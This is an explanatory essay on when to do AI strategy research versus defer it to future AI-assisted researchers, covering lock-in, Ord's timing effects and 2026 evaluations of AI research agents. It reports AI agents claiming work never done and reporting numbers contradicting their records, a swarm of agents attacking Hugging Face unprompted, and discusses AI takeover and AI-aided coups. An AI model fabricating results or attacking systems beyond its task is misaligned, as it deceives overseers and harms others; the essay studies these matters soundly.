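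Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The case for a permanent ban doesn't depend on learning more later. But a later Congress could repeal the ban, whereas nobody may be able to undo the creation of an AI system that people can't control. Someone unsure about a permanent ban could therefore support one for the same reason that the government preserved the site, if they trusted later politicians to lift it on good evidence.

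### What people can't leave to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some problems besides alignment are worth preparing for now, either because they will arrive before superintelligent AI can help or because their solutions will stop being available before then. They are answering the argument that only alignment matters, since a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence will take over whatever else people have prepared for, and an aligned one can help them solve their remaining problems. They accept this argument in some cases. They see limited value in searching for drug candidates by hand if AI will soon search far faster, or in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, though they would like at least a few people to know the subject.

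MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the risk of people using AI to seize power to come earlier than the risk of takeover by AI itself, since taking over is surely easier for AI systems that have help from willing humans who already hold some power. They suggest that a group might gain complete control of a country using AI of intermediate ability. A more powerful AI couldn't then restore the balance, because the group would control that too.

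To be useful here, a researcher would have to work out in advance which abilities would let a small group rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and what would stop such a group. A narrower question is what an AI system should do if a president gives an order that may conflict with the constitution, and how confident it should be of the conflict before refusing.

The claim about order rests on plausible reasoning, as nobody has yet seen such a takeover. There is better evidence for the broader claim that serious problems will arise before superintelligence. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Past dictatorships are an uncertain guide to whether an AI-backed regime would last. Many ended because the dictator died or the army changed sides, and AI might make a ruler less dependent on an army.

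### Precedents and time lags

The rules for dealing with a problem may be settled long before the problem arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of autonomous weapons, where norms governments set now could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, according to US treasury secretary Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

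Liao's comments suggest two research questions: which decisions humans must keep making, and how an error elsewhere could spread into those decisions. The answers would be more useful before generals reorganise their armies around a rule that nobody has defined.

The evidence that early rules persist is rather thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example is space law, where the most recent significant international agreement has remained effectively unchanged for nearly sixty years. That is a single case, and for most of those years few countries could do what the agreement restricts. Other agreements have ended once a party no longer wanted them. In 1972 the US and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, and the US withdrew thirty years later.

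Voluntary promises can weaken much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and OpenAI made a matching commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but judges that they hadn't given the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the documents in which AI companies specify how their systems should behave, may not last either. Early versions could set the character of later, superintelligent advisers, but companies can rewrite the documents.

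To include this doubt in the earlier calculation, suppose that an early choice has only an even chance of lasting and that people can otherwise revise it freely. If the decision has a 10% chance of closing each year, waiting three years for the answer then loses 11% of its value instead of 22%. Lock-in is therefore a weaker reason to hurry than it sounds, unless somebody can explain why this particular choice would last. It is more convincing when the people who gain from a choice also gain the means to defend it, as with a seizure of power, than when only a signed document protects the choice.

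Time lags are easier to establish. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would speed this up much, because people still have to meet, learn and agree. Even small agreements take time. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in September Bessent talked with He Lifeng, China's vice premier, about a channel through which either government could quickly warn the other if something went badly wrong with an AI system, and that it still wasn't operating in mid-November. Two months is not unusually slow for diplomacy, but it is a long time if AI is changing every few weeks.

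The lags also affect who will be in charge. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins will probably still be there when it matters most, with much of the knowledge they brought to the job. The questions to answer beforehand include what they will need to understand and which institutions they will need to have ready. We know more about how long leaders stay in office than about how long precedents last, because the law often sets terms of office, but this continuity ends with the next election or change of chief executive.

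Some people have influence now that they will lose. Machine learning researchers, for example, can refuse to work for a company that crosses certain lines, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union so they can refuse together. Most of that influence will disappear once AI can do their jobs, so advice on which lines to choose would be of little use to them afterwards.

### Agreements made before anyone has won

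Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the US and China could promise now that whichever of them wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. After the race, the winner would no longer have this reason to share.

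A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources and a 20% chance of all of them give a country the same share on average, so the argument works only if the first fifth is worth more to the country than each later fifth. Suppose a share's value is its square root. The guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, and the 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A country that has already won is choosing between 0.45 and 1, so it keeps everything.

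Overconfidence could end the chance of a deal before anybody wins. If each country again values a share by its square root, one that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above 36%, so two such countries could reach a deal. If each thinks its chance is 80%, each will want at least 64%, and no division satisfies both. Research that gave the two governments a more realistic view of their chances might make an agreement possible, but it could also prevent one by revealing which would win.

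Enforcement is the larger difficulty, because the loser would have to rely on the winner's promise when it could no longer punish the winner for breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such commitments credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI could help. Before the parties sign, researchers would have to explain what each side could verify, what would still bind the winner, and which event would bring the terms into force. There is no close historical parallel, so the evidence that such an agreement would last is weaker than for ordinary treaties.

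Something similar could happen within a country. Almost everyone in the US might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions.

The US and China are at least talking while the outcome is still open. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November. Before the November summit, Bessent described plans to work out how the two countries could warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. An agreement to divide the gains would be far more ambitious, and there may be little time to negotiate it.

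## When research effort is worth most

The best time to do research depends on more than when people need the answer. If the minister will decide about the seabed in ten years and the study takes two, the biologist could start this year or in seven years. She'll know more about what to look for if she waits, but starting early may lead to other useful things, so the same two years of her work may be worth much more at one time than the other.

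Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the main reasons for this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He was writing for people who try to reduce the risk of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Their work takes decades, so they can choose what to do first.

### Ord's five effects

The main reason to work later is what Ord calls nearsightedness, which means that we see problems less clearly the further in the future they are. He imagines someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She might then find that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. She could not reasonably have foreseen this, but the value of her work would have depended less on luck if she had waited.

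Suppose only one of five approaches to a problem will turn out to matter, and in ten years everyone will know which. Someone who picks an approach at random today has a one in five chance of being right, so a year of her work now is worth, on average, a fifth as much as a year of work done then.

Course setting, or finding out whether people are heading in the right direction, is worth more the earlier it happens. If ten people will each spend ten years on one of five approaches, and only one approach is useful, an early study that rules out three of the others raises the chance that each person's work is useful from 20% to 50%. Over 100 researcher-years, that adds 30 useful years. The same study halfway through would add only 15. Ord's example is a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists.

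Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep. A university degree is more useful at 22 than at 60 because there are more years left to use it. Organisations can improve themselves too, and Ord thinks reducing their risk of collapse is particularly important.

Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thinks that an early hour spent persuading others to join a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Returns this high can't last, because the people who are easiest to interest join first. Growing too fast can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

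The last effect, serial depth, is the number of research steps that people must do one after another. If a problem takes ten such steps and each takes a year, hiring a hundred people won't solve it in two years. Ord says he is least certain about this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, and he couldn't tell how to weigh an early start against the risk of working on the wrong problem. Business may be a poor guide, since companies mostly choose projects they already know how to finish.

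Ord therefore concluded that people should spend more of the following decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until afterwards. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, political influence and willing supporters, because people can redirect them when they discover what matters.

He also guessed at the size of these effects, without measuring them. He found it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could produce ten times as much value. A factor of ten isn't far-fetched. In the example with five approaches, early work is worth a fifth of what it would be worth later. If there is also an even chance that somebody else would have done the work anyway, which a later researcher could check,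 its value falls to a tenth.

It is hard to do better than guess how nearsighted we are. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a planned project to estimate this from how well people had predicted the remedies for past problems, which seems the right sort of evidence. We are also nearsighted about which early work will be wasted. The article warns that researchers might spend years on making deep neural networks safe, only for human-level AI to arrive with an entirely different design. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are still deep neural networks, so that warning would have put people off a sensible choice, although work tied to the details of older networks may still have been wasted.

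### Reasons to start some research early

Ord thought people might need to do some research early to learn whether a risk is credible, to give the subject academic standing, or to sustain a movement that would otherwise have only abstractions to discuss. In each case, the research is worth doing early because it helps with course setting or growth.

One reader who commented on the essay went further, arguing that a movement needs interesting research to form around, because a movement that only talks about research will attract people who like to talk rather than people who want to do research. The reader also thought that concrete work teaches things that planning can't. For example, a biologist who has spent a week filming the seabed knows how often the cameras fail, and will design a better two-year study. The reader added that a movement may disband or its members may lose interest, which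 is a reason to use their labour while it is available.

Another reader asked whether the 25 to 35 years Ord expected before most of the risk from AI was a long time. If AI arrived in ten years, and most safety research would otherwise have happened after twenty, people who started early would have done a large share of the work done before it arrived. Their work is valuable only if nobody else would have solved the same problems in time, and later researchers couldn't do so if AI arrived early.

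Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, modelled this argument by comparing safety work aimed at AI arriving within twenty years with work aimed at AI arriving in the following fifty. He reasoned that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so going from 10 to 20 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth less the more work others will do.

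The comparison depends on three ratios, and for each he used the median guess of a few colleagues. They thought early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. Work done now for early AI would be 1.5 times as relevant, because people could see more clearly what it would need. Later AI would receive ten times as much work in total by the time it arrived. On these guesses, an extra year of work for early AI was worth about three times as much as an extra year for later AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

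That calculation ignores the possibility that work attracts more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, so that adding 1% to all the work done so far on a problem also adds 1% to all the work done later. People had already done about three times as much work for later AI, so a year's work added a smaller percentage there. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work for earlier AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

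The five guesses of how much more work later AI would receive ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. Using 1.4 instead of 10 in the first model gives 0.46, which favours work on later AI. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for calculating it. Ord accepted the argument in a note he added to his essay, calling it a major reason to do direct research early as a hedge against the risk arriving sooner than expected.

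### Was the advice right?

Ord took his dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. Those estimates were current in 2014, and many forecasters have since moved theirs much earlier. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when the problem is ten years away than when it is thirty.

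In January 2026, Toby Tremlett drew Effective Altruism Forum readers back to the essay and asked whether people had spent the decade well. He invited readers to vote on whether they should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. One commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed to solve big problems, and that people had repeatedly taken resources away from projects that were good at producing growth. Another suggested funding The School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose more meaningful careers. A third said she chose her answer largely because she thinks people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Three comments can't settle the question, and we can't test how a different mix of work would have turned out.

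Funding, at least, did grow. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* roughly estimates that funding linked to effective altruism grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, or more than sixfold overall. It lists the FTX Foundation among the funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation, went bankrupt within three weeks of the analysis being posted on the forum in October 2022. Growth can therefore reverse, as the reader who wanted to use labour while it was available had warned.

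Cook and Corlouer (2022) used the kind of quantitative model that Ord had hoped somebody would build. They tentatively conclude that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing risks from AI, and in some cases up to 35%, depending largely on when the funders expect human-level AI. After five years, with no new money or investment returns, a fund that spent 5% a year would have 77% of its capital left, and one that spent 35% a year would have 12%.

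### Planning when the date could be almost anything

In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for transformative AI. He defines this roughly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His own median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, has a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that ends some time after 2050.

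Ord applies this to writing a book, which he used to think would take too long. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, from planning it to people reading it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI's arrival. It is still the better choice if, before that reduction, it was more than 1.25 times as valuable as something with an immediate impact. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should stick with it about half the time.

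The calculation assumes that help matters equally whenever AI arrives. Suppose it matters three times as much if AI comes within five years, because fewer people will have prepared. The early case then accounts for 0.6 out of 1.4, or 43%, of what is at stake, and the book keeps only 57% of its value. Ord similarly acknowledges that safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Also, a book due in 2031 can't help if AI arrives in 2029, while work designed for an early date often remains useful if AI comes late.

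Still, Ord lists research fields, organisations, doctorates and foundational research among the things that take years to become useful, and suspects that people working on AI undervalue them. He recommends that governments and academics do more to prepare for early AI, but thinks that specialists may already have gone beyond hedging against it to betting on it. He isn't sure, because it's hard to know everything they are working on.

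His argument still includes nearsightedness. If AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the technology may be different, and nobody knows who will be running the US. He is therefore less keen on research tailored to the details of today's world, however urgent it looks.

### Waiting for a faster computer

Nearsightedness means not knowing what to work on, but even someone who knows exactly what to do can have a reason to wait if their tools are improving quickly. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works out when astronomers with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run should wait. The paper is partly a joke (according to a footnote, it took two days to write), but the mathematics is sound.

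In the form of Moore's law used here, the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. Someone who waits s months before buying gets a machine 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes s + N × 2^(−s/18) months from now.

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, and a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, waiting the first month delays the start by a month and shortens the calculation by about N × ln 2 / 18 months, or N/26. When N is less than 26, the delay is longer than the time saved, so it is best to start at once. For a longer calculation, it is best to wait 26 × ln(N/26) months and then buy a new computer, which could do the job in 26 months.

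A 52-month calculation should therefore begin after 18 months, when computers are twice as fast and the job takes 26 months. It finishes in month 44, eight months sooner than if it had started immediately. A 104-month calculation should begin after 36 months and finishes in month 62. Each doubling of the job's length adds only 18 months to the finishing date. For a 40-month job, the astronomers could wait two years and finish at the same time as if they had started now.

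The rule is sensitive to how fast computers improve. If they double in speed every 24 months, the threshold rises to about 35 months, and the 52-month job should wait 14 months instead of 18. If doubling takes 36 months, that job should start now. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same reasoning to scientific computing, cautions that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) proposes a revised law in which growth stays high but gradually slows.

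### The wait calculation for starships

*Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) asks when travellers should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. Those who leave early may be overtaken by people who leave later in faster ships. If everyone expects this, nobody sets off, which Kennedy calls an incentive trap. But he found a best date to leave. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that, with growth of 1.4% a year, this date is about 635 years away, when the voyage would take 145 years.

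The computing rule gives nearly the same answer. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, starts from a speed of 150 kilometres per second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. If we read the 1.4% as growth in the energy available, speed doubles about every 100 years, because it rises with the square root of energy. The threshold is then 100/ln 2, or 144 years, and the best wait is 144 × ln(12,000/144), or about 640 years. A ship that leaves then will overtake every ship that left earlier and arrive before any faster ship that leaves later.

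With growth of 2% instead of 1.4%, the travellers would arrive about 200 years sooner. Nobody can forecast growth over six centuries to within half a percentage point, so the exact date means very little. The useful result is that steady progress gives a reason to wait, but only for a limited time.

### Why research is different

The astronomers can take time off because other people are improving the computers. A commenter on Centauri Dreams described a calculation that took a year on a $100,000 machine in 1982 and would later have taken under two hours on a $400 home computer. But the commenter had learned something in 1982 by writing and testing the code, and noted that if everyone waited for faster computers, nobody would buy the slow ones and progress would stop. In many research fields, the people who would be waiting also make the tools. If a method improves only while somebody works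 on it, and everyone takes 18 months off, the 52-month job still takes 52 months and finishes in month 70.

Early work can also be worthwhile even if much faster tools soon arrive. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars, cites the 26-month rule and reports that processor speeds quadrupled soon after its author's team finished building a special parallel computer. The machine had still made a new method of analysis feasible. Someone who leaves a question to future AI researchers is also counting on a better tool, and needs to ask who will be improving it in the meantime.

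Better tools rarely speed up every step of a project equally, so it is better to begin early on the steps that aren't getting faster and leave the others until last. Suppose a 52-month project consists of 26 months of fieldwork, which faster computers can't shorten, followed by 26 months of computing. If the fieldwork starts now, computers will be about 2.7 times as fast by the time it ends, and the whole project will take about 36 months. Somebody who applied the waiting rule to all 52 months would start in month 18 and finish in month 49, thirteen months later than if they had started the fieldwork now.

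The waiting rule finds the earliest finishing date, but a researcher with a deadline may not need to finish that early. If a decision will be made in month 48, starting the 52-month calculation now would make the astronomers late, so they must wait for faster computers. If the decision comes in month 60, they can do other work until month 53 and then finish the calculation in under seven months. But this plan leaves no room for error. If computers turn out to double in speed every 24 months, the astronomers will finish in month 64, after the decision, whereas if they had started in month 18 they would have finished by month 49.

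## The argument for leaving questions to better-equipped researchers

Unlike the astronomers who wait for a faster computer, someone who waits for better AI may not have to do the research at all. They have more to gain by waiting, but more can also go wrong. *Which questions can't we punt* makes the case for waiting in AI strategy, the part of macrostrategy that deals with AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar wrote it with Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026.

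They argue that there are more open questions about AI strategy than today's researchers have time to answer. At some point AI will greatly increase how much of this research people can do, and more people will probably take an interest in it too. Extra research done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before that point or makes AI's help come sooner or work better. They conclude that researchers should mainly inform the decisions people will face before that help arrives, even if this means postponing questions that seem more important in the end. They call this a "just-in-time" perspective.

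Suppose ten people work on a question now, and research capacity later grows to 100 times that, the equivalent of 1,000 people. In five years, the ten do 50 researcher-years of work, which the larger workforce could do in 18 days. A year of one person's work now saves the larger workforce about nine hours.

How much value the early work loses depends on how long the larger workforce has before people need the answer. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model assumes logarithmic returns, so an extra researcher-year is worth half as much when the total is twice as large. If the larger workforce takes over after five years and spends one more year on the question, the total is 1,050 researcher-years, compared with 60 if the ten researchers had carried on alone. An extra year of early work is then worth about 6% of what it would have been without the larger workforce. If people need the answer only two months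 after the takeover, it keeps about 24% of its value. "Orders of magnitude" is therefore right for distant decisions but too strong for decisions made soon after the larger workforce takes over.

### The early period

The post defines the early period as ending a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level, which allows time for the new capacity to produce some results. It gives an "eyeballed guess" that the period will last about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from the date of the post, the period would end in early 2031, with a range from August 2027 to 2041. A question about a decision due in 2029 could be deferred if the period ends in 2027, but is urgent if it ends in 2041.

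The early period is defined by research capacity, so nobody knows how much will happen before it ends. It will include a great deal of upheaval if AI becomes good at strategy only after transforming other kinds of work, but it may be fairly quiet if AI becomes good at strategy early. Either way, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob expect the period to end before superintelligence arrives, unless AI improves extremely fast. They assume that small transformations will tend to come before big ones of the same kind, so people with somewhat better AI than ours can make many of the decisions about very advanced AI.

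They sort the questions worth keeping into five clusters.

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Understanding the early period | Which AI capabilities will come first? Which human institutions will still matter? |
| Preparing for early challenges | Could AI seek power, or help people stage a coup, before superintelligence exists? |
| Looking ahead | Which early choices will be hard to reverse? What would leave people in a good position afterwards? |
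| Exploring the available levers | Which kinds of work should people automate early, and what would it mean to do it well? |
| Clarifying foundational questions | How should we describe the way AI systems reason and behave? |

Some of these questions are about later periods, but only in general terms. A diagram in the post places questions by the period they concern and by how specific they are, and the further ahead a question looks, the more general it has to be to stay on the list. The three are sceptical of working backwards from the very distant future to what we should do now, because the reasoning has to pass through several eras that we can barely imagine. (They keep the foundational questions partly because AI may be slower to invent new concepts than to work with existing ones, which is a separate argument.)

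For later-stage questions, such as how to govern space, they reverse the usual burden of proof. Researchers should assume that such a question can wait unless they have a positive reason to think it timely. The field's importance and neglect aren't reason enough, though people in AI strategy often defend their choice of topic this way. They always make an exception for asking when an issue will arise, because the answer determines whether other questions about it can wait.

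Wrongly deferring a question is the worse mistake, though, because somebody may make an irreversible decision without the answer, whereas wrongly keeping one only wastes some of the researchers' time. Perhaps for this reason, the post recommends a quick first attempt even at deferred questions, partly in case they were misjudged. Spending two weeks on each of twenty questions would take one person about nine months, which seems worthwhile if it reveals that one of the questions bears on a decision due in 2028.

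### What later researchers would have to do

Deferring a question pays off only if later researchers take it up, are good at it, finish before the decision and convince whoever is deciding. The post mostly assumes these things. If each had an 80% chance, independently of the others, all four would happen only 41% of the time. (Toby Ord has replied that such doubts make timing one factor in choosing a question but not a filter.)

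If research capacity grows 100-fold, work on some questions may grow by much less. AI companies may prefer to use the capacity on products or on their next models, and new questions will keep coming up. If the number of pressing questions grows 20-fold, each will get on average only five times as much work as now, and researchers will still be short of time. A question that no company or ministry has any reason to ask might get no work at all. Still, the argument can hold even for fairly neglected questions, since a question that got only a tenth of the expected increase would receive ten times as much work as today.

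The later researchers also have to finish in time, and even 1,000 of them couldn't shorten the wait to see whether seabed animals return. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Questions that people can answer by thinking are therefore better to defer than questions that need fieldwork or negotiation, as long as the thinking doesn't require a long series of steps that each depend on the last.

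Sometimes people could delay a decision until the research is done. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a while, so that society could use superintelligence to think about who should own the stars before anyone claims them. Somebody would have to draft the agreement before anyone is able to send probes.

Better-equipped researchers could find the right answers and still be ignored. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. Officials may treat AI advice the same way and follow only the parts they like. There is some evidence that people do listen to AI. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023,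 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, but a politician who changes course on an AI's advice risks much more than someone who becomes a little less sure about a conspiracy theory.

A minister who would ignore a machine might also ignore the marine biologist working today. But the biologist has years to explain her results, answer critics and wait for a more sympathetic minister. An AI that reaches a better answer a month before the decision doesn't have time for this. The lead time for an answer includes the time people take to believe it, which may be longer when the answer is surprising and comes from a machine.

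### How well AI did research in 2026

Whether AI will be good at open-ended research is the easiest of the four conditions to test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to a leading conference.

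The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little human help. But the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and presented the negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats and continued. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they had been told to use what was left. This is a problem for using such agents in strategy research, which consists largely of working out what would settle a question and noticing when an approach has failed.

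Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading a machine's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when one experiment was repeated with it, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so forecasts of what the next models can't do may also be wrong.

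A larger test followed in October, with newer models. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these follow-ups. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and had no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

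The standard was demanding, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition, and scores differed a lot between models. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while six of the nine agents never passed it. GPT-6 Astra's lead may reflect rapid improvement, but it is the least reliable figure because the model also judged all 135 papers, including its own. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and found no significant misreporting, and they saw agents abandon attractive claims that didn't hold up. How often agents fabricate results may vary a good deal with the model, the task and the way people check.

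*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 119 existing runs on 12 research tasks and found that only 16–29% of the improvements that agents claimed were real. Someone who received 100 such claims would have to check them all to find the 16 to 29 real ones. If checking takes people nearly as long as doing the work, a hundred times as many claims adds very little to what they know. However, the agents leave a complete record of what they did for people to check, which human researchers rarely do.

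The AI companies' own reports are more optimistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had, by its own measurements, built an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. Yet people still set the priorities and chose which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

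Outsiders can't easily verify figures like these. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before automating it completely, so a company reporting on itself can understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

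### From twice the output to a hundred times

None of this evidence measures strategic research capacity, but one estimate gives an idea of how far there is to go. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa had Claude check the mathematics but did not have another person check it.

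Starting from his minimum of two, output would have to grow another 50-fold to reach 100, which is between five and six doublings. He published in July 2026, so reaching 100 by early 2031 would require output to double about every ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected much faster growth. They estimated that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if trends continued until it matched human effort. At that rate, it would go from matching human effort to 100 times as much in about 17 months.

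So a guess of five years isn't unreasonable. But MacAskill and Moorhouse were estimating effort, and 3.1 days of agent time per human day evidently haven't made the judgement of OpenAI's researchers three times as good. Kwa's estimate is also for people who spend much of their time coding. A strategy researcher who writes almost no code would gain less from the same agents, so the count may have hardly begun for her.

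### Answers that nobody can check

AI has improved fastest where a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code and data behind a published paper and get the same results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had more or less solved it. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks with a fixed score on which agents have beaten human experts, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. An agent can try such a task a thousand times and keep whatever scores best. Even OpenAI's figures on how often its agents succeed cover only tasks whose true outcome the company could establish.

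Few answers to strategic questions can be checked against outcomes, because nobody can run the 2030s repeatedly to see which rules prevent a coup. The argument for waiting therefore depends mainly on how much of what AI learns from checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if an AI system built up a good record on forecasts and mathematical problems, where people can eventually tell whether it was right, its users might reasonably trust it somewhat on more controversial matters. In the seabed case, nobody can check a prediction about the next thirty years before the minister decides. But if an AI had correctly predicted the first two years of recovery at fifty other sites, its prediction would be worth considering. Its prediction for the thirtieth year would deserve less confidence than its prediction for the second, because slow processes that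 have little effect in two years may determine the outcome after thirty.

Developers could also train AI on a good reviewer's opinions instead of a score. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. If such reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use them to train better AI researchers. But both papers in the study were bad, so, as Kirgis and colleagues note, nobody can tell from it whether the reviewers recognise quality or simply reject everything.

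Human strategists also rarely find out whether their advice was right, so they may be less skilled than their reputation suggests. Deferral only requires later researchers to be better than today's. Some of them will use AI to read, calculate and raise objections while supplying the judgement themselves, and they could do much better than today's researchers even if AI agents working alone stay mediocre.

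The evidence from 2026 therefore affects when the early period ends more than the argument for deferring. If AI becomes good at building AI before it becomes good at strategy, many decisions about an intelligence explosion will have to be made before AI can help with them, so today's researchers should defer fewer questions. Someone with an unpublished strategy report could test AI's ability at strategy directly by giving the report's central question to an agent and grading the result, as the machine-learning researchers did. The grader could judge the reasoning but not whether the conclusion was true. Even so, if experts repeatedly found the agents' reports better than their own, that would be a strong sign that the early period was ending.

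### Making the help come sooner

The argument for waiting does not apply to work that improves or hastens the AI help, and such work may be very valuable. On the figures used earlier, a person who spends a year on it adds as much research time as they use if they make a workforce equivalent to 1,000 people available nine hours sooner. The extra time matters only for decisions that would otherwise come too early, but it can matter a great deal for those. If a decision falls one month before the help would have arrived, bringing the help forward by three months gives the decision-makers about 167 researcher-years of work to draw on instead of none.

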